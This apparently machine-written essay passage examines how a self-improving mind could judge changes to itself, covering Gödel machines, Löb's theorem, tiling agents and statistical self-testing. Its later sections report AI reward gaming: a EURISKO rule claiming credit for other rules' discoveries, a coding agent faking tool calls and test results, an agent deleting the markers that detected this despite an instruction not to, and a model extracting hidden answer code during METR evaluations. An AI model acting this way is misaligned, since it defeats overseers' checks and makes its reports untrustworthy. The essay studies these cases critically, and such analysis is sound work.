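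That speed-up came from favouring programs related to ones that had already worked. In Levin search, every bit removed from the description of a useful program halves the time needed to find it. If experience gave a mind a vocabulary in which a 100-bit program took only 20 bits to write, the factor would fall from 10^30 to about a million. The same vocabulary would make other programs longer and harder to find, so the benefit would depend on the mind's future problems resembling its past ones.

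### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more practical standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits on the same machine has a higher expected score in a given set of situations. The standard takes the machine's speed and memory as fixed and counts time spent thinking against the program's score.

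Suppose a delivery planner has ten seconds to produce a route. One method saves 20 minutes of driving but takes 60 seconds to run, and another saves 12 minutes and takes eight seconds. The planner should use the second. On a computer eight times as fast, the first method would take 7.5 seconds and would become the better choice. Choosing a method also takes time. If the planner spent nine of its ten seconds choosing on the original computer, it would not have enough time left to run either method.

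By this standard a best program always exists, since a machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must have the highest score. Finding it is hard, though, because even 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10^301 programs, far too many to test.

Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on all sufficiently hard problems. For example, a planner that does not know its deadline could run its method with a limit of one second, then two, then four, and so on. It needs a computer at most four times as fast to be sure of matching a planner that knows the deadline. A mind might well accept a factor of four, but a constant as large as Levin's 10^30 would be useless.

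### Is all intelligence specialised?

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem and concluded that a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He also pointed out that every intelligent system we know is specialised: a Go program in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

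Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that anyone would use it to argue about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky himself compares rules for predicting coin flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and terrible for most others. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 7 heads and 93 tails, the first rule still gives 73%, while Laplace's gives about 8%.

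After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the first rule on the 73% coin, and it also adapts to any other fixed bias. But it misses patterns in the order of the flips. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads every time, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in the world we live in, where patterns tend to continue. Evolution did not prepare people to walk on the Moon, but they can do it because learning from experience works there too.

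Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing than Chollet's. Chollet is right that a method's success depends on the problems it is used on, but that set of problems can be very broad. Chollet's octopus example is stronger, because it concerns assumptions that may be built into human brains. Yudkowsky answers that people at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes. His claim about the robot is a guess, but flying aeroplanes does show that people can work around the limits of their inherited skills.

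In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) revive the case for specialisation. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is bad at chess by the standards of ordinary computer programs, and that people overlook such weaknesses because they compare themselves with one another. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

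That reply is correct, but the chess example also counts against them, because people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. A mind that can design a specialised tool does not need the skill itself, and a digital mind could install the tool as one of Sotala's modules. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This would be a serious problem if every task had to be learned separately, but Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that many tasks share enough structure for one learner to handle them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for a system that learns important new tasks quickly, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by generality.

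### What "most effective" can mean

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that generality is meaningful only relative to a particular distribution of tasks, and the same holds for the effectiveness of a method. In the earlier example, A beats B by 55% to 50% when the two problem types are equally common. If four-fifths of the problems are of type two, B wins by 68% to 34%, even though neither method has changed.

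A mind that does not know what problems it will face might prefer to avoid the worst outcome. If it knows the mix of problems, it can always do at least as well on average with A or B as with method C, which solves half of each type. But C solves 50% whatever the mix, while A and B could each fall to 20%. The chooser that is right four times in five does better than C, solving at least 68% of either type, as long as it stays equally reliable. Learning to recognise kinds of problem may therefore help a mind in an unfamiliar environment more than perfecting any one method.

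"Most effective" can then mean the highest expected score on the problems a mind expects to meet, within the time and memory it has. The mind can compare its methods this way without knowing whether a better one exists among the programs it has not tried. But its expectations may go out of date, sometimes because the mind itself has improved. A planner that becomes good at delivery routes in small towns may start to receive work in large cities, where a different method it has already tested would work better than the one it kept.

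## Can a mind prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A mind that cannot test every version of itself might instead reason about a change before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out this idea in detail. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed arithmetical statements that refer to themselves.

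A clear advantage of proof over testing is that it could let a machine compare two policies before following either. A machine cannot test how well a policy would serve it over its whole life, because the test would last just as long.

### How a Gödel machine works

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the ordinary work, such as planning routes, while the searcher looks for proofs. The machine can rewrite both.

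Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements the searcher accepts without proof. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Other axioms give the machine's own starting code, bit by bit. This is not circular, because a program can contain a full description of itself. The environment axioms describe how the world responds to the machine's actions, using probabilities where the designers are unsure. The utility axioms define the goal. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility at time t is the total reward r that the machine can expect from then until its life ends at time T:

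u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Time spent searching for proofs is time not spent earning rewards, so the machine has to take that cost into account too.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them much as Levin search does. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory. An invalid step therefore cannot get in. Alongside the proof, each program can write a candidate rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof ends in this statement, for some time t₁ that has not yet passed:

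u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its current code, including the searcher. The right-hand side therefore accounts for every rewrite the machine might still find.

### One rewrite, followed through

Schmidhuber mentions a machine that earns rewards by pressing a lever. Suppose it will run for 1,000,000 steps and can earn one point every ten steps. Its original solver spends the first 600,000 steps on preparatory calculations that earn nothing, then presses the lever for the remaining 400,000, earning 40,000 points. The searcher evaluates a rewrite that drops the calculations and just presses the lever. Installing any rewrite takes ten steps.

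The searcher sets t₁ at step 100,000. If the machine switches then, 899,990 steps remain after installation, enough for 89,999 points. If it does not switch, it earns nothing until it either finishes its calculations or installs a different rewrite. Suppose the searcher needs at least ten more steps to complete another proof. No other rewrite could then start work before step 100,020, which leaves time for at most 89,998 points. Switching is better by at least one point, so the machine rewrites itself. The proof needed only an upper limit on what further searching could achieve, not a prediction of what the searcher would find.

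Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, because the machine has proved that it would do no better by waiting for another. But the rewrite is optimal only compared with what this searcher could still achieve, as judged by these axioms and this utility function. A better searcher might have found the same rewrite at step 50,000 and gained almost 5,000 more points. The claim also assumes that the axioms are consistent, since from contradictory axioms the machine could prove anything, including that it should erase its own memory.

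### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Some of those statements may be about useful rewrites. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine that accepts only proved improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. In the paper's simplest model, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than an old one, the machine has to prove that the old one will never output 1. For some programs this is true, but the machine can't prove it from its axioms.

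Other improvements have proofs that are too long to find, the same problem that makes Hutter's algorithm impractical. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people rarely wait for a proof. An engineer who replaces one chess program with another that won 900 games out of 1,000 has made a sensible choice without proving anything about the next game. A Gödel machine could make the same choice only if its axioms let it treat those results as evidence about future games.

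Small changes may have much shorter proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a robot with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can easily prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. So it can rewrite its plans for tonight and leave the rest alone.

### Rice's theorem

A mind cannot avoid searching for proofs by building a program that correctly reports, for every proposed change, whether it is an improvement. This follows from a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice about properties of what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, in every case, whether a given program has it. Being better than the current program is a property of this kind.

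Moser and colleagues show how to build a program that defeats any given checker. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a program that outputs 1 would be better. The new program runs the checker on itself, then outputs 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong either way, because it has either approved a program that is no better or rejected an improvement. Letting the checker toss coins and requiring it to be right only two-thirds of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and return the more likely verdict.

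A mind cannot escape this limit by making its searcher cleverer. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers a machine whose workings and outside sources of information are all computable. A single fixed program could simulate all its rewrites, so the machine can never decide a problem that no program can decide.

Schmidhuber thinks the theorem has little practical importance, because it concerns infinitely many cases and a real machine will meet only a finite number in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues' results partly support him. A checker that considers only what a program does in its first T steps can run each candidate for that long. The program that defeats other checkers fails here, because running the checker inside itself would take more than T steps.

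But the guarantee then covers only the measured score. In another of their examples, a program solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes it fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a verdict on a change and is always right. A Gödel machine doesn't need one, because it can ignore any change it fails to prove useful.

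### Axioms that misdescribe the world

Suppose the calculations that the lever-pressing machine dropped would have produced a schedule for oiling the lever. Without oil, the lever jams after 1,000 presses, but none of the machine's axioms include this fact. The proof contains no mistake, yet the machine earns 1,000 points instead of the 40,000 it would have earned without the change.

Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms describe many possible worlds and the probability of each. The machine then proves that a rewrite raises its expected utility, given those probabilities. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that somebody has to choose the starting probabilities, and argues that proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the axioms,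 not that the axioms are true. Schmidhuber also suggests that, since physical computers sometimes make errors, a realistic machine would have to treat even its theorems as only probably true.

### Attempts to build one

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical Gödel machine existed yet, and that building one would probably require choosing the axioms and proof searcher carefully. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, later worked on an implementation, which he described in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013).

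Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, variables and list of unfinished tasks. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. He considered this part of the problem solved. But the searcher also needs a formal description of how Sleight works before it can prove anything about itself, and in October 2013 he was still writing one. He didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that contained the prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem, discussed below, as a possible obstacle.

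More recent systems still use the name "Gödel machine" but don't require a proof that a change is an improvement. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) lists several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, that rely on measured or learned improvement instead. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate and acknowledge that its guarantees are weaker.

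### Why a mind can't simply trust its own proofs

After its rewrite, the lever-pressing machine stops proving things, so the searcher can predict everything the new program will do. Most self-improving minds would want a successor that keeps reasoning, ideally better than they do. They could not predict all its decisions, so they would need a general reason to trust its conclusions. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat this as part of the problem of making self-improving agents reliable.

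Suppose the successor uses the same proof system, T. It seems obvious that a mind that relies on T should trust a successor that also relies on T. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why T cannot justify that trust. Write □P for "T proves P", and T ⊢ P for the fact that T does prove P. The theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T can prove that any proof it finds of P would be correct, it can already prove P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove its own reliability on a question only when it can already prove the answer.

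The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. It then proves "if T proves L, then P". It can also check its proof of L, so it proves that T proves L. From these two results it proves P. T can follow this argument too, so T ⊢ (□L → □P).
2. Now suppose T ⊢ (□P → P). Combined with step 1, this gives T ⊢ (□L → P).
3. But "□L → P" is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can check that proof, so T ⊢ □L.
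4. Steps 2 and 3 together give T ⊢ P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then "□P → P" means that T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in a similar way once they can express self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

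### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of similar agents, which can do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose a delivery planner takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule but runs twice as fast. The planner would like to argue that its successor will do only what T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and therefore that whatever its successor does will be safe. To use this argument for any action b, it needs

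T ⊢ (□(b is safe) → b is safe).

If T proved this for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is safe, including driving into the river. So if T proves only true statements, the planner cannot use this argument to approve its successor, even though both have the same standards. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's claim that a Gödel machine's first rewrite accounts for all the later ones. He points out that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving that its consequences, including later rewrites, are good overall. His claim holds whenever the machine finds such a proof. But if the new version will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs, the most natural way to prove that those rewrites will be good is to assume that the proofs can be trusted.

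Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which holds once the limit is large enough. The paper also applies the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. One program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program play each other, each copy's cooperation depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem guarantees that each will find such a proof if it can search far enough. The theorem rules out a general assurance that all of T's proofs are true, but it still allows agents to rely on one another in particular cases.

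### Weaker successors and endless delay

An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. But an agent using T₀ cannot approve a successor this way, so the chain ends after five rewrites.

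A mind could start at T₁₀₀₀ to allow a thousand rewrites, but it would have to choose that limit in advance. Each successor would also be able to prove slightly less than the one before, which is odd for a mind trying to improve. A delivery planner would rarely need the lost theorems, since ordinary arithmetic is enough for most reasoning about programs. The more serious problem is that the rewriting has to stop when it reaches the limit.

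*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two earlier constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent falls below a chosen level of strength. It also suggests the simpler precaution of letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a self-modifying mind, this could mean barring changes to some of its code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their own solutions partial and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

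An agent's trust in its future selves can be as harmful when it is too strong as when it is too weak. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent has to press a button at least once, on any day it likes, and fully trusts its future selves. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and that such proofs are reliable, so it concludes that it can safely leave the button until tomorrow. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. In their model, simple approaches either allow this mistake or prevent the agent from approving even obviously safe rewrites of itself.

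### Does probability solve the problem?

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so a mind that accepted strong evidence instead might avoid the limit it sets. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a statement turns out to be true. The program sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities, so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the program priced a recognisable group of statements at 30% and they kept turning out to be true, a trader could profit by buying shares in them, so the program has to learn to raise the price.

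Such a program can learn a kind of trust in itself. It becomes almost certain that its axioms will not lead to a contradiction within any particular length of proof, even one far too long for it to check. It also learns to rely on its future probabilities. If it assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more now. Löb's argument does not apply, because it requires a proof of "if T proves P, then P", and the program is only almost certain of that statement.

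This solves only part of the problem. The program learns these things eventually, but with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It learns to trust a future self that is the same program after more computation, so the result does not cover a successor with a new design. The result also concerns beliefs, whereas a mind considering a rewrite has to choose an action.

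Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, working notes that build on these results, considers agents that make mistakes about their future choices. A mistake worth up to one point of utility weakens the guarantee by one point, and the guarantee becomes exact only if the mistakes shrink to zero as the agent learns. These results replace the logical obstacle with the practical question of how well a mind can predict what it will do after a change.

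### What proof can still do

A mind can often prove a narrower claim than "this change will make me better", such as that a new program gives the same answers as the old one in less time. For example, the faster of the two Fibonacci programs keeps two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers in memory and at each step replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + b). The first pair is correct, and each step turns a correct pair into the next correct pair, so the program gives the right answer for every input. Counting the steps proves that it is also faster on all but the smallest inputs. A mind could therefore swap one program for the other without predicting the outside world or trusting a new way of reasoning.

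People have proved similar things about much larger programs, though with great effort. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, while the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. They also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

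AI systems can now write some formal proofs. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems. A proof counts only if a trusted copy of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts it. Lean's check shows that the theorem follows, but not that a rewrite has improved the agent, so the researchers still measure the agent's performance on a set of problems.

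A delivery planner could use proof in the same limited way. Before adopting a new method, it might prove that the method never plans a route along a road marked as closed, always finishes within a fixed number of steps, and cannot alter the code for the emergency stop. But it could not prove that the new routes will be faster next winter, because that depends on the traffic, so it would have to try them.

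## Can a mind find out by testing itself?

Suppose the delivery planner runs its old method on 100 problems and its new one on another 100. The old method solves 50 and the new one solves 52. This is very weak evidence that the new method is better, because there is a more than 80% chance that the scores of two identical methods would differ by at least two problems.

### How many problems does a test need?

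A tester can see a difference where none exists, or miss one that does exist. Researchers often accept a 5% chance of the first mistake (5% significance) and a 20% chance of the second (80% power). If the old version solves a share p₁ of all problems and the new version a share p₂, the number of problems each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much luck affects the two scores. To distinguish a version that solves 50% of problems from one that solves 52%, the planner needs about 9,800 problems per version.

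If each problem takes ten minutes, a single machine would need 136 days to test both versions. A thousand copies could do it in a little over three hours, so the digital mind Sotala describes would have an advantage. But it would also need thousands of independent problems, because a thousand routes through the same three streets would provide little more evidence about the planner than the first few.

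Larger gains are much easier to confirm, because the number of problems needed falls roughly with the square of the difference. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 problems per version, and telling 50% from 75% takes about 55. A mind could therefore confirm its first big improvements with few problems, but it would need far more per test once it had fixed its obvious faults and had only small gains left to find.

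The planner can often save work by giving both versions the same problems. Problems that both solve or both fail then cancel out. If d is the share of problems on which the versions disagree, the number of shared problems needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the new version solves a problem that the old one fails in 6% of cases, and the reverse happens in 4%. Their results differ on 10% of problems, so testing both versions on the same 1,960 or so problems is enough to detect the two-point gain. Using the same problems reduces the number needed most when a change leaves most answers as they were. The reduction is smaller for programs built on language models, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If each version had about a one-half probability of solving every problem, independently of the other, their results would differ on half of the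 problems and the number needed would return to about 9,800.

### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Now suppose the planner makes 80 variants, all as good as the original. Each would solve 50% of problems in the long run, and the planner scores each on 60 independent problems. Luck typically moves a score by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores will on average exceed the true value by about 2.4 times that amount, or 16 points, so the top-scoring variant will appear to solve about 66% of problems even though it is no better than the original.

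Choosing the top scorer can still help despite this selection error. If the variants' true abilities also varied, typically by five points either way, a variant that scored 66% would on average have a true ability of about 56%. The planner would be right to keep it, but should expect it to score about 56% in future.

A held-out test corrects the estimate, because the winner's luck on the first set of problems does not carry over to new ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system uses benchmark scores to help choose which agents to modify next. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 programming exercises used in one search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was real but smaller on the full benchmark than on the search exercises.

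A held-out test gets less reliable each time a mind uses it to make a choice. If the planner ran all 80 variants on the held-out problems and kept the winner, it would bring back the selection error that the test was meant to remove. Even with 9,800 problems per version, about two out of 80 useless changes would pass as improvements at 5% significance.

Testing in stages reduces the number of test runs a search needs. Zhang and colleagues first gave each agent ten tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed got more tasks, for a total of 60. An agent that solved more than 40% of those and ranked in the top two so far got 200 in total. If 60 of 80 variants pass the first stage and ten pass the second, testing takes 5,200 runs, compared with 16,000 if every variant gets all 200 tasks.

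Some good variants will fail the early stages by chance. A variant that solves 45% of tasks in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of missing the 40% mark on 60 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps these variants in an archive, so it can still build on them.

### Changes that interact and harms that come late

Some changes help only in combination, so a mind that tests them one at a time can miss them. For example, a live traffic forecast is useless to a planner that can't change its route mid-trip.

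Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten possible changes make 1,024 combinations. Measuring how changes interact also takes more data than measuring what each does alone. To find out whether one change's gain is two points larger when another is present, the planner would need roughly 78,000 runs, about four times as many as it needs to detect a two-point gain from a single change.

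Rare harms also take many tests to find. If a change causes a crash on one trip in a thousand, the planner has to run about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. Some harms can't appear in a short test. A planner that records every trip might become slower as the record grows, but short tests that each start with an empty record won't show this. Running a million copies for a day each would not show what happens on day 400, so the mind would have to run some copies for longer, or run them faster.

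### EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976, was the first prominent program to test and revise its own methods, which were heuristics, or rules of thumb. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which used heuristics to explore mathematics. Lenat and Brown (1984) concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM had apparently stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

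This turned out to be much harder than expected. AM had made discoveries by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that this worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. Heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp, and the same kinds of change almost always turned a good heuristic into a useless or harmful one. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled entries, such as conditions and actions. Small changes to these entries usually produced a rule that was at least meaningful.

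If a mind tries to improve by guessing and testing, but nearly every guess is useless, better testing won't help much. The mind first needs a way of describing its methods in which small changes are worth trying.

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic that could edit concepts could also edit heuristics, including itself. Each heuristic had a rating from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with its usefulness. In arithmetic, EURISKO could multiply numbers quickly but was slow to find all the ways to factorise one. From this experience, it wrote a heuristic to look for a fast way to compute any inverse operation before using it. But judging a heuristic took about ten times as much work as judging an ordinary concept, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic led to good ones.

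The program's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for general design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these design rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it built new fleets that each followed one and broke the others, then made them fight. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations that fit the same battle.

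EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most other players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and sank five, leaving it with 81 against 15. It won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so a fleet with an even chance in each battle would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning both.

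The second win was also a partial held-out test. The new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of the program's general heuristics about the game still held. One was to choose a value near an extreme but not at it, and it quickly led to a nearly defenceless ship that proved important in the final.

EURISKO won with Lenat's help. During its 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every twelve hours, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. The split is his own judgement, and testing it would have required runs without his interventions. But even at 40%, the program's contribution was substantial, because he credits it with all the innovative designs.

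EURISKO also had trouble with its own ratings. One rule it wrote reached nearly the highest possible rating without discovering anything useful. The rule looked for highly rated discoveries and added its own name as their creator, so it received credit for the work of other rules. Ordinary safeguards did little good because the rules could edit them too. The eventual remedy was a small section of protected code that no rule could change.

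The program made less progress at deeper kinds of self-modification. EURISKO could edit its own control procedure, which chose what to work on next, but every attempt introduced bugs. In 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program considered about 1,000 new concepts and produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to promise automated super-mathematicians, but none had appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour, but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. EURISKO's record is open to a similar complaint. It shows that a program can find useful new rules by testing them, but not how far EURISKO could have gone without a person removing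 the bad ones each morning.

### When the score becomes the target

EURISKO's fleets won partly by exploiting oddities in the rules. For example, a hit to a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most such discoveries had little to do with real naval design. He wanted to win the tournament, so this didn't matter to him, but it would be a serious problem for a navy that used the game to choose its ships.

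This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. A variant can raise its score by getting better at the task or by exploiting a weakness in the test. A search that selects changes only by score will keep both kinds, and the more variants it tries, the more weaknesses it is likely to find. Testing on more problems reduces selection error but not the error from exploited weaknesses. If the planner is scored on delivery times it records itself, a change that makes it record earlier times will work as well on 10,000 trips as on ten.

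Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents, which ran on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a very long exchange, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any of them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

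Over 150 rounds of modification, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then imitate tool calls undetected. The scoring code was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming happened more often when the agents could see the code.

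The agent may not have been trying to cheat. Its new code replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, which could pass for routine cleanup. But this makes the problem worse for a mind that tests itself, because a harmless-looking change can break the test and then win by a wide margin. The researchers found the fault by looking at the agent's changes. If they had gone by scores alone, they would have preferred this agent to the one that had made real progress.

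Gaming a test can also make an ability hard to measure, even when the testers know it is happening. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In some tasks the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

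| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same evaluation. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which seems right for measuring what the model can do within the rules. But this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide range in the middle row. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model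 was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR could at least decide for itself how to count the model's cheating. A mind that tests itself may also control the counting rule, and a lenient rule would make its changes look better. In the extreme case, it could edit the score directly, which is a form of wireheading. Protecting the scoring code, as in EURISKO, prevents direct edits but does not stop a variant from finding weaknesses in the test. Someone still has to examine how the winning variants got their scores.

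### Improving without benchmark scores

One way to avoid rewarding such tricks is to stop using scores to choose between variants. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that decides which changes to keep by reading their code. The paper's co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine would accept only changes proved to be improvements.

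In each round, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately in a fresh copy of itself. Automatic checks then exclude copies that don't compile, can't load their tools or have changed files they shouldn't. The agent compares the remaining changes to find which complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, then rewrites a compatible set as a single new version. If this version passes further checks of basic operation, it replaces the old one.

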